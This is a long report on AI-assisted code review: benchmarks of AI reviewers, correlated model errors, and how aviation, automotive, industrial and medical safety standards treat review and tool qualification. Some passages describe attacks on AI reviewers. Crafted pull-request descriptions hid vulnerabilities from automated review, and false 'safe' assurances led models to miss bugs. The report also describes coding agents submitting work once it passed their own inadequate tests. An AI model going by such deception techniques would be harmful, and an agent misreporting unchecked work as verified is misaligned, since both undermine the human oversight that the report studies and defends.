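A team that merges code nobody understands builds up what Rahman and colleagues call understanding and ownership debt. This can happen even when the code is short, readable and correct, because the next developer still needs to know what it assumes. For example, a pump's code might include a three-second delay that depends on the type of battery. An engineer who later installs a newer type should reconsider the delay, but will only do so if somebody remembers that it depends on the old battery.

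Suppose, using invented numbers, that the submitter understands 70% of the agent's changes and the reviewer understands 50%. If whether one understands a change is independent of whether the other does, neither understands 15% of the changes (0.3 × 0.5). If they struggle with the same changes, it could be as many as 30%. For a team that merges 200 changes a month, that is 30 to 60 changes that neither person understands. The share was presumably much lower when developers wrote their own code, since they usually understood what they had written.

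Teams also learn from reviewers' comments, and the survey suggests these comments are changing. When the author is an AI system, respondents ranked writing feedback and considering the design lower among the activities that take their time, and running the code higher. Among 195 people who described how their communication had changed, 28% said it had become more transactional, with less teaching. A few respondents said they now wrote fewer educational comments when a change looked like unedited AI output. These are rankings and recollections, and Rahman and colleagues didn't follow any project to see whether its developers came to know less.

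Teams could preserve some of the lost knowledge in writing. One respondent's team updates the agent's instruction file whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code. A line in that file about the battery would be available to every later developer and agent, whereas a colleague's spoken explanation may be forgotten or lost when she leaves. But somebody has to know the reason before the team can write it down, and has to notice when a new battery makes the line out of date.

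## Whether AI reviewers can replace or support human ones

Teams use AI reviewers in three ways. In assisted review, a person reads the change along with the AI system's comments. In screening, the AI system decides which changes a person needs to read. In AI approval, changes merge without a human reader. During assisted review, the person may still find a defect that the AI reviewer missed. Under AI approval, the missed defect goes straight into the product, as it does when screening lets a defective change skip human review.

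Evidence that AI can support human reviewers doesn't automatically show that it can replace them. An AI system that finds many real bugs can be a useful assistant even if half of its comments are wrong. To approve changes alone, it also has to recognise when a change is good enough to merge.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The most informative test so far is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of these bugs before the changes were merged. People later reported and fixed the other half, and the researchers traced each of those through the version history to the change that introduced it.

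Each AI reviewer received the proposed change, its description and the project as it stood at the time, but no hint that there was a bug. It could search the project and run code. It then listed its findings, most severe first. Three language models voted on whether any of the first five findings described the known bug.

| AI reviewer | Found, of bugs people caught before merging | Found, of bugs people caught after merging | Findings per review | Cost per review |
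|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (a smaller model) | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 | $1.22 |

Over both halves, Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, about five months older, found 47.7%, so results from earlier models go out of date quickly. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers but raised only 10% of the issues the humans raised. That study counted every kind of suggested improvement, not just bugs, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a good part of the difference is probably due to ChatGPT-4 being a much older model.

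The scores on public projects may overstate the models' ability, because some of the fixes could have been in their training data. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 800 bugs from two private code bases at a large company, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. About a fifth of the drop occurred because only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. The researchers suspect that the private code also requires more specialist knowledge. Memorized public fixes could explain some of the rest.

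AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. They also did worse on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. Their odds of detecting a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. Human reviewers of Chromium OS had the same weakness, so an AI reviewer doesn't reliably catch the bugs that people miss.

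The AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. They mostly read code, and running it took up about 8% of their steps. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model endorsed a condition that did not do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it should.

### How people compare on the same bugs

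Yang and colleagues write that humans alone catch 50% of the benchmark's bugs, the best AI reviewer 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The human figure reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, not a test of human reviewers. They chose 500 bugs that people had caught before merging and 500 that people had missed. If they had chosen 300 and 700, the human score would have been 30%. The combined figure is also calculated from this split, by adding the half that people caught to the 64.2% of the other half that the AI reviewer caught.

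The benchmark can still say something about replacement. Let h be the share of bugs that human reviewers really catch. At the rates in the table, Opus 5 working alone would find

0.796h + 0.642(1 − h)

of the bugs, which is more than h whenever h is below about 76%. If people catch 30%, close to the typical figure for inspections, Opus 5 would find 69% and the two together 75%. For ordinary changes in public projects, this is better support for Monperrus's proposal than the studies he cites.

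The figures warrant caution because the benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't measure how well human or AI reviewers catch bugs that stay hidden for years. The selection steps also didn't establish that anybody had reviewed the changes whose bugs surfaced later. Opus 5 still missed a fifth of the bugs that people had pointed out, and a team that removed its human reviewers would miss those bugs too.

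The paper also reports that people are better than AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. The sampling could have produced this pattern too. Users report crashes after a release but hardly ever report code that is awkward to change, so severe bugs are bound to be more common among the problems that surface late.

### Approving a change without a human reader

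An AI reviewer can find most bugs and still judge poorly whether to merge a change. If it reports six problems in every change, one of them will often be a real bug, but whether it reports any problems won't show which changes are faulty. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models to accept or reject finished implementations of real requests from Python projects, using hidden tests to determine which were correct. The models were right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

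A wrong approval also harms later work. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's code from earlier requests. The agents submitted work once it passed their own tests, even when those tests missed a mistake. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code, and the agents eventually fixed only 14–33% of the test failures.

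On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when, after learning that verification had failed, they had one chance to repair their work. The agents evidently needed an outside check, which in this experiment was a set of tests written by the projects' developers. The result supports independent verification, but a human reader doesn't always have to do it.

AI reviewers are also more vulnerable to deliberate deception. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which carefully refined pull request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated review. Descriptions can fool people too, but an attacker can't test them on a human reviewer hundreds of times before submitting the change, as they can with an AI.

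Yang and colleagues conclude that AI approval is justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences. A weaker form, in which AI leaves the only reviews, is already used more widely than that. Most of the reviewed agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had only AI reviewers, although a maintainer may have read some of them without commenting.

### Letting AI choose what people read

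*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that screens code changes using fixed policies, a risk score, a language model's review and automated checks. It merges the changes it considers low-risk and sends the rest to human reviewers. By the time of the paper, RADAR had merged hundreds of thousands of changes, which developers later reverted at a third of the rate of other changes.

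That comparison doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because RADAR selects the safest changes, which should need fewer reverts whoever reviews them. A stronger finding is that Meta saw no loss of safety when it raised the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which let many more changes qualify. These are the company's own figures, and the paper leaves the rate of escaped defects to future work.

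Screening can increase the number of defects people find even if it occasionally lets a dangerous change through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of a company's 1,000 monthly changes contain a dangerous defect and that reviewers who must read everything find 30% of them, or six. A screening system then merges half of the changes without human review, including two of the dangerous ones. If the reviewers read the rest no more carefully than before, they find 30% of the remaining 18, or about five. If the extra time lets them find 40%, they find about seven. Reviewers must find more than 33% of the remaining dangerous changes to catch more than they did without screening.

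Whether an AI system helps human reviewers depends on how often it misjudges a dangerous change and on whether managers let the reviewers keep the time it saves. If a company instead gives them twice as many changes to review, it loses the benefit and still has the misjudgements.

### What AI comments do to a human reviewer

The best evidence on assisted review is an experiment with professional developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in small Java and Python programs. They analysed 72 reviews by 28 working developers and one former developer. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT's paid version. In the rest, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted issue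 and presented it as machine-generated.

| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | All issues reported (mean) | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| A review listing every planted issue | 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews made people report more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two independent developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional ones people found themselves averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's additional ones averaged 1.6. The reviewers saved no time, because they had to read GPT-4's comments and check them against the code, and they were no more confident in their reviews.

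The unchanged 50% is surprising because GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers kept most of what it wrote. If they had also found half of the remaining issues, matching their rate when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to GPT-4's comments drawing developers' attention to the places it had marked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from its reviews. GPT-4 may also have mostly found issues that people would have found anyway.

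Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small. Their statistical model estimates that GPT-4's reviews had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from roughly half the odds to double. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and no replication with a current model seems to have appeared. In the third row of the table, people accepted the AI comments when they were complete and correct, so a better AI reviewer should raise the share of defects that an assisted reviewer reports. The comments might still distract reviewers from other parts of the code, which would matter most for defects that the AI misses.

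The researchers recommend that developers review the change before reading the AI comments. This takes more time, but it keeps the comments from influencing their own reading.

Other evidence on time is mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many AI comments, but the average pull request took longer to close. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review duration by 23%. If that duration includes waiting for a reviewer, reviews could finish sooner without saving anyone working time.

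*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects before and after they adopted AI reviewers. The time to a decision per thousand changed lines fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in projects that introduced AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 days to 5.9 in projects that moved rapidly to AI agents. The study found no matching improvement in quality.

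Zhong and colleagues, however, define quality as the absence of warning signs in the process, such as an oversized change or a missing description. The warning sign that increased most was a single reviewer covering at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer set to comment on every pull request automatically produces this sign. The study therefore gives no evidence that these projects caught either fewer or more defects.

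It does show how assisted review can come close to approval by the AI. In most reviews that an AI agent started, the agent posted a summary of the change and the human replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change.

### When the writer and the reviewer miss the same defects

A coding agent usually checks its work before submitting it, so the reviewer sees only the defects that the agent overlooked. Suppose the agent overlooks 30% of its defects and the AI reviewer misses 30% of defects in general. The share that gets past both depends on whether they overlook the same ones:

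```
unrelated misses:                                  0.30 × 0.30 =  9%
reviewer misses 80% of what the writer overlooked: 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%
```

In the second case, the reviewer's high average is weak evidence of how much it adds. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this case is the one to expect when both models come from the same family, because they were trained on similar data in similar ways. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also can't tell whether the code does what somebody wanted, because it has only the code to go by. CRBugBench doesn't settle the matter, because its changes date back to 2015 and people must have written much of the code. An AI reviewer might do worse on another model's mistakes.

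Two papers on tasks other than code review suggest that using a reviewer model from another company may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew.

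*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

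The two models' misses were clearly correlated. In the runs behind the 56.7%, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, compared with about 24 expected if their misses were unrelated. Song's results warrant caution because only ten of the 30 items were code, no one checked the automatic scoring by hand, and the original output of the same-model reviews no longer exists.

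The CRBugBench experiments, which were larger, support the same conclusion. Three independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined into one list, found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before the code was merged and 53.6% of those caught later. Three reviews by three different models found 66.8% and 52.8%. Using different models brought no advantage, although the model that combined the lists may have discarded some correct findings.

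Which model writes the code and which reviews it can matter more than whether the two models differ. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming contest problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original or a corrected solution as the final version.

| Writer and reviewer | Wrong solutions repaired | Correct solutions broken | Share correct, before and after |
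|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by itself | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude, reviewed by itself | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

The model that wrote better code was also the better reviewer, and its code got worse when a weaker model from another company reviewed it. Contest problems come with a complete specification, which most pull requests lack, so both models might be worse at telling correct code from incorrect code in practice.

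### Reassuring evidence that is false

Companies often give an AI reviewer the results of static analysis, expecting the two kinds of tool to correct each other. Liu and Gao tested what happens when the analysis is wrong. They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, and asked models from four vendors whether each function was safe. Some functions came with a false assurance, for example that the code checks the size of a buffer when it doesn't. Others came with a false alarm that a check was missing.

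False alarms did little harm. The models looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and often disputed the claim. But false assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, because the models tended to accept them without looking. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points.

This resembles both an omission error by a human reviewer and the Selenium case, where the models relied on a description of what the code should do. A chain of automated checks could therefore be weaker than its length suggests if one tool wrongly labels code "safe" and that label leads the next tool to do the same.

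Telling the models to be sceptical of assurances didn't reliably help. Having a model check each claim against the code in a separate step worked better, and recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The researchers made up the false assurances and tested functions in isolation, so the size of the problem in real projects depends on how often analysis tools wrongly report that code is safe.

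### False alarms and the defects gained

CRBugBench doesn't report a false-positive rate, because each change has one known bug and nobody sorted the other findings into real problems, matters of taste and mistakes. On bugs that people had caught before merging, Opus 5 wrote about three more findings per review than Opus 4.8 and detected the known bug within its first ten findings 14.5 percentage points more often. A team that switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would read roughly 21 extra findings for each extra known bug detected. For bugs that surfaced after merging, it would read about 19.

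Even if all the other findings were false, checking them all could be worth the team's time. If each finding took three minutes to check, which is only a guess, the team would spend about an hour on each extra bug. By Wagner's figures, removing a defect after release takes many times as long. Reading only the first few findings would take even less time per bug, since 89% of the correct ones were among the top three.

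The calculation assumes that people judge the twentieth finding as carefully as the first. Someone who has dismissed 19 in a row may dismiss the next one too, even if it is the one about the infusion pump. Song's results suggest that the AI reviewers' severity labels are only a rough guide to which findings deserve attention. The cross-model reviewers labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of those that matched no planted error.

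False alarms cost more when an AI reviewer acts on them itself. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, each one could turn a working program into a broken one. If w is the share of submitted programs that are wrong, f the share of those that the reviewer repairs, and b the share of correct programs that it breaks, then review does more good than harm only if

w × f > (1 − w) × b

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it repaired 30% of the wrong programs and broke about 12% of the correct ones. At those rates, more than 29% of the programs would have to be wrong for the review to fix more programs than it broke, and only 9% were. As coding agents improve, a smaller share of their programs is wrong, so a reviewer allowed to rewrite code has to become much better at leaving correct code alone. If the reviewer can only comment, a person or a test can still reject its bad suggestions.

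## What safety standards require of code review

The regulated code that Monperrus exempts from his proposal must meet safety standards. Four of these standards cover aircraft, road vehicles, industrial equipment and medical devices. All four predate coding agents, but their rules on review and on software tools still apply to AI-written code.

### One function at several integrity levels

An integrity level sets how rigorously a project must develop and check software, according to the harm a failure could do. Identical code could belong at different levels depending on where it is used. For example, a function might average the readings from three temperature sensors in an aircraft. If it feeds a passenger's screen that shows the outside temperature, a failure endangers nobody, so the function belongs at Level E of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which sets no objectives at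 that level. If a failure would make slightly more work for the crew, the function belongs at Level D. If an engine controller relies on the average to prevent overheating, and a wrong value could bring the aircraft down, the function belongs at Level A.

A separate safety assessment decides the software level. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning implicit in DO-178C. They point out that if the assessment wrongly puts a Level A function at Level D, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them.

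| Standard | Field | Edition | Grades, from least to most strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | December 2011 | Levels E, D, C, B, A |
| ISO 26262, part 6 | Road vehicles | December 2018 | ASIL A, B, C, D |
| IEC 61508, part 3 | Industry in general | 2010 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | 2006, amended 2015 | Classes A, B, C |

Level A is the strictest grade for aircraft, while Class A is the least strict for medical devices. Carmakers derive the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from three estimates listed in Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022): how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the driver could control the result. If a brake controller could lock the wheels on a motorway, for example, the harm could be severe, the car would often be in that situation, and the driver would have little control.

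### What reviewers check under DO-178C

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software meets its rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows other methods if they are equally safe. The FAA's guidance is nearly the same.

Under DO-178C, developers refine the aircraft's requirements in stages until they have low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. A low-level requirement for the temperature function might be: "Return the mean of the three readings, in hundredths of a degree. If one sensor has failed, return the mean of the other two." The standard sets six objectives for checking the source code.

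| Check the code against | A reviewer's question about the function | Required at levels | Independent check at levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements | Does it leave out a failed sensor? | A, B, C | A, B |
| Architecture | Does it take its readings from the component that the design specifies? | A, B, C | A |
| Verifiability | Can testers exercise every part without altering the code? | A, B | None |
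| Coding standard | Does it follow the project's rules on names and complexity? | A, B, C | None |
| Traceability | Does each part of the code implement a requirement? | A, B, C | None |
| Accuracy and consistency | Can the arithmetic go wrong? | A, B, C | A |

Arithmetic errors can be hard to notice. Suppose the function stores the sum of the readings in a 16-bit variable, whose largest value is 32,767. At 20°C, each reading is 2,000 and the sum of 6,000 fits, so a test at room temperature would pass. At 120°C, the sum is 36,000, which typically wraps round to −29,536, and the function reports about −98°C for an overheating engine. EASA lists arithmetic overflow among the errors that source code reviewers should look for, along with division by zero, corrupted memory and badly managed interrupts.

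Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that developers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and each piece of code back to a requirement. If a coding agent adds a step that smooths the readings and no requirement calls for it, a reviewer working under DO-178C has to object, even though she might welcome the step in an ordinary pull request. The written requirements also give her some of the shared context that agents' pull requests often lack.

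None of these six checks applies at Level D. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of that level, developers test the finished program against its high-level requirements but do not review the source code.

The standard also leaves the method of review open. In *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024), AdaCore, which sells tools for this market, counts 31 objectives for reviewing and analysing everything from requirements to test results. It estimates that a conventional project meets 29 of them through review. DO-178C mentions a checklist or similar aid, but a team may choose between a Fagan-style inspection and something less formal. The team must record which version it reviewed and what discrepancies it found.

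### Who counts as independent

Independence under DO-178C means that someone other than the developer does the check. According to AdaCore, 16 of the 31 objectives require it at Level A, seven at Level B and none at Levels C and D. In Holloway and Graydon's list for Level B, six of those seven concern requirements and algorithms, and one concerns source code.

LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a toolmaker's summary of the official explanatory material, adds that the reviewer needn't work for another company or report to a different manager. Independence is meant to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the code and its verification. For the same reason, at the levels that require independence, the person who wrote the code can't also write the tests for the low-level requirements.

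With a coding agent, it is less obvious who the developer is, but the purpose of the rule favours treating the engineer who prompted the agent as the developer. If she misread the requirement about failed sensors, her prompt probably contains the same mistake, and she will accept code that repeats it. A company might argue instead that the model wrote the function, so she can act as the independent reviewer. If she counts as the developer, a review by only the person who invoked the agent, as in many of the pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied, wouldn't meet the independence requirement at Level A or B. Having one agent write both the function and its tests wouldn't serve the rule's purpose either.

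### Cars, industrial equipment and medical devices

ISO 26262 rates methods instead of setting objectives for each check. Part 6 covers software, and its current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO confirmed in November 2024. These are its ratings for three ways of verifying a software unit, the smallest separately testable piece of a program:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
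|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Highly recommended | Recommended | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Inspection | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static code analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the code, while an inspection follows a formal procedure. The ratings for static analysis have become stricter. Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, which refers to the 2011 edition, lists static analysis as "highly recommended" only from ASIL B upwards.

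These methods are alternatives, so a carmaker can choose a combination of them if it justifies the choice. For a brake controller at ASIL D, it would struggle to justify counting a colleague's quick "looks good to me" as an inspection. A lightweight review could qualify if the company defined a procedure for it, including what reviewers must check and record.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, applies to systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) rise with the amount of risk the system has to remove. Part 3 requires a review of every module of code, which can be an inspection by one person, a team walk-through or a formal inspection by a team. The standard recommends formal inspection at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. Its graded rules on independence mainly concern the later assessment of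 whether the whole system is safe. An independent person can do this assessment at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

IEC 62304 is less specific about review. It requires manufacturers of medical devices to verify each software unit in Class B, where a failure could cause a minor injury, and in Class C, where it could cause death or serious injury. They must set acceptance criteria in advance, and in Class C these must cover, where relevant, matters such as event sequence, fault handling and behaviour at boundary values. But manufacturers choose how to verify each unit and may rely on tests. The standard therefore doesn't explicitly require a second person to read the code, even in Class C, which could include the software for an infusion pump's alarm.

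### Review as one check among several

None of the four standards relies on review alone. Under DO-178C, developers also test the program against its requirements and with abnormal inputs, then measure how much of the code those tests executed. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

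The standards also don't set a detection rate for review. A project complies by doing the required checks and keeping the evidence, however many defects its reviewers find. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who were instructed to consider security found far more defects than those who weren't, but both groups could have filled in the same review record.

Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasons behind DO-178C's objectives and often found none in the standard or its supporting documents. They report that the committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed on which objectives to include but not on the specific reasons for them, and agreed even less on why objectives were assigned to particular levels.

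### When a tool can replace some of the checking

Engineers have long used conventional code generators, which translate a precise model, such as a diagram of a control system, into a programming language. Checking all of their output by hand would waste much of the benefit, so the standards let a project check less if it first shows that the tool is trustworthy. In aviation this is called tool qualification, and DO-330, published with DO-178C in 2011, describes how to do it. The tool must provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

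The required level of tool qualification, from TQL-5 up to the strictest, TQL-1, depends on what the tool's errors could do:

| Possible effect of a tool error | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It puts a mistake into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It misses a mistake, and the project has also dropped other work because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
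| It misses a mistake | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Holloway and Graydon describe the evidence required for the two lowest levels. For TQL-5, the project must define in detail what it needs the tool to do and show that the installed tool does it. The project must also control the tool's versions, assess the tool's known problems and have its own processes independently checked. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was built, including more detailed requirements and proof that the program meets them. At TQL-1, the toolmaker has to develop the generator about as rigorously as Level A flight software.

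Some companies have done comparable work. Ansys, for example, supplies a safety case and reports from the certification firm TÜV SÜD with its code generator SCADE Suite KCG.

A project can also use an unqualified code generator and check all of its output. EASA's *Proposed CM-SWCEH-002 Issue 1*, a draft memorandum under the previous standard, DO-178B, required developers to qualify a code generator if they wanted certification credit for using it. Commenting on the draft, the British company QinetiQ asked EASA to make clear that developers could use a generator without qualifying it.

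When a tool's output goes into the product, IEC 61508 requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification, based on testing and a history of successful use. Without that evidence, the project must have effective ways to control the faults the tool introduces.

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker instead considers whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely the rest of its process is to prevent or catch the error. If it has high confidence in the rest of the process, the tool needs no qualification. The carmaker therefore has to judge how well its own reviews and tests work. A carmaker that relies on review to catch errors in AI-written code would have little published evidence to support high confidence.

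### Why a language model is hard to qualify

*Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from ELISA, the Linux Foundation's project on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that AI results are probabilistic, which fits badly with a qualification process designed for predictable tools. An engineer can partly solve this problem by running a fixed model on her own computers with fixed settings, which often makes it repeat its answers exactly.

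But repeatable answers can still be wrong. A conventional generator always turns an addition symbol into the same pattern of code, so once engineers have tested that pattern, the result applies to every program that contains it. A general-purpose language model accepts any request in ordinary language, and a test showing that it writes the temperature function correctly from one sentence doesn't establish that it will do so from a slightly different one. The project would also struggle to write the tool's requirements, because "produce correct code for any request" gives a tester nothing specific to check.

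To show statistically, with 95% confidence, that a model gets fewer than one function in 10,000 wrong, testers would need about 30,000 representative tasks without an error, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. DO-330 doesn't set such a rate, but the example illustrates the difficulty. Testers would also have to establish that all 30,000 functions were correct, and the result would apply only to the version tested. If the supplier changes the model, the project has to assess the effect of the change and may have to repeat the tests. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice, the project can't be sure which version it used.

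ELISA's slides also list questions about how a tool was trained, whether its false positives and false negatives can be estimated, and whether its decisions can be explained. The maker of a TQL-1 code generator for Level A software would need much more evidence of this kind than suppliers of general-purpose models normally provide.

An AI reviewer would face a lower formal barrier. If it only replaced the human check of code against low-level requirements, it could miss a mistake in the code but not introduce one, so TQL-5 would be enough even at Level A. TQL-5 requires no evidence of how the toolmaker built the tool. The project would still have to specify what the reviewer must detect and show that it does. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so it would fail a requirement to find every departure from the specification.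 It might meet a narrow requirement, such as flagging each division that has no check for zero, but a static analysis tool can often do that already.

DO-178C requires only that a tool provide confidence equivalent to that of the process it replaces, and a supplier could reasonably object that human reviewers miss defects too. But the standard gives no figure for human review to compare the tool against.

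### Treating the output as hand-written code

A project can use a model that nobody has qualified if it treats the output like code an engineer typed and applies every check for the relevant level. At Level A, an independent person must compare the temperature function with its requirements and architecture and look for errors such as overflow. The model may save time in writing the function, but reviewing only a sample of changes, as Osmani recommends for ordinary software, wouldn't be enough.

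The checks also depend on requirements that exist independently of the code. ELISA lists a use of AI that could undermine this, which is inferring what existing code is meant to do and writing requirements to match. Suppose the temperature function wrongly includes the failed sensor in its average. A model that reads the code might write, "Return the mean of the three readings." The code meets this requirement, but the requirement omits the rule about failed sensors. Somebody who knows the aircraft would have to check the new requirement against the system's needs before anyone used it to review the code.

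### What regulators and standards bodies have said

Most recent statements on AI from these bodies concern AI inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway and makes decisions during a flight. A language model used to help write an ordinary program isn't on board, and the finished program can be as predictable as any other.

| Body | AI as a development tool | AI inside the product |
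|---|---|---|
| EASA | General position on AI-based tools, September 2026 | Proposed rules, November 2025 |
| FAA | No specific position apparent | Roadmap for AI safety |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No specific position apparent | Draft guidance, January 2025 |
| SAE and EUROCAE | No specific position apparent | Joint standard in preparation |
| ISO | Appendix to a draft standard | Specification for road vehicles, 2024 |

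EASA has the clearest position on tools. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends the existing principle for code generators to AI, though the paper doesn't mention coding tools. EASA's November 2025 proposed rules for AI-based systems in aviation leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

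The FAA doesn't appear to have published a specific position on using language models to write airborne software. Its *Generative AI Tools and Services* governs the agency's employees and contractors. AIN's *FAA sets interim AI policy* (2025) reports that staff may not cite generative AI as direct evidence for a decision, but this doesn't restrict what a manufacturer may use. The roadmap described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* covers AI in airborne and ground systems.

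The FDA's draft guidance likewise concerns medical devices that contain AI. The agency doesn't appear to have issued any specific guidance on language models as coding tools, so manufacturers have to rely on its general rules on software.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard known as ED-324 or ARP6983. According to EUROCAE, the standard covers aeronautical products that implement AI and had a target date of 30 June 2026. By June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) was reporting a plan to publish it at the end of the year. SAE has also published a technical paper, *Culture Clashes* (2026), which warns that language models' output is error-prone and may not meet the quality requirements of safety-critical systems. The paper doesn't represent SAE's official position.

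According to ELISA, ISO's draft standard 22440 on functional safety and AI has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard could give projects a more suitable way to qualify these tools than DO-330, but as a draft it doesn't yet provide an agreed one. ELISA concludes in its slides that qualification credit for an AI tool still requires a human in the loop.

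## How far human review can be relied on in safety-critical software

Safety standards specify which checks a project must carry out, but not how many defects those checks must find. To judge how much protection review gives, a manufacturer has to look at projects that kept records.

### Inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

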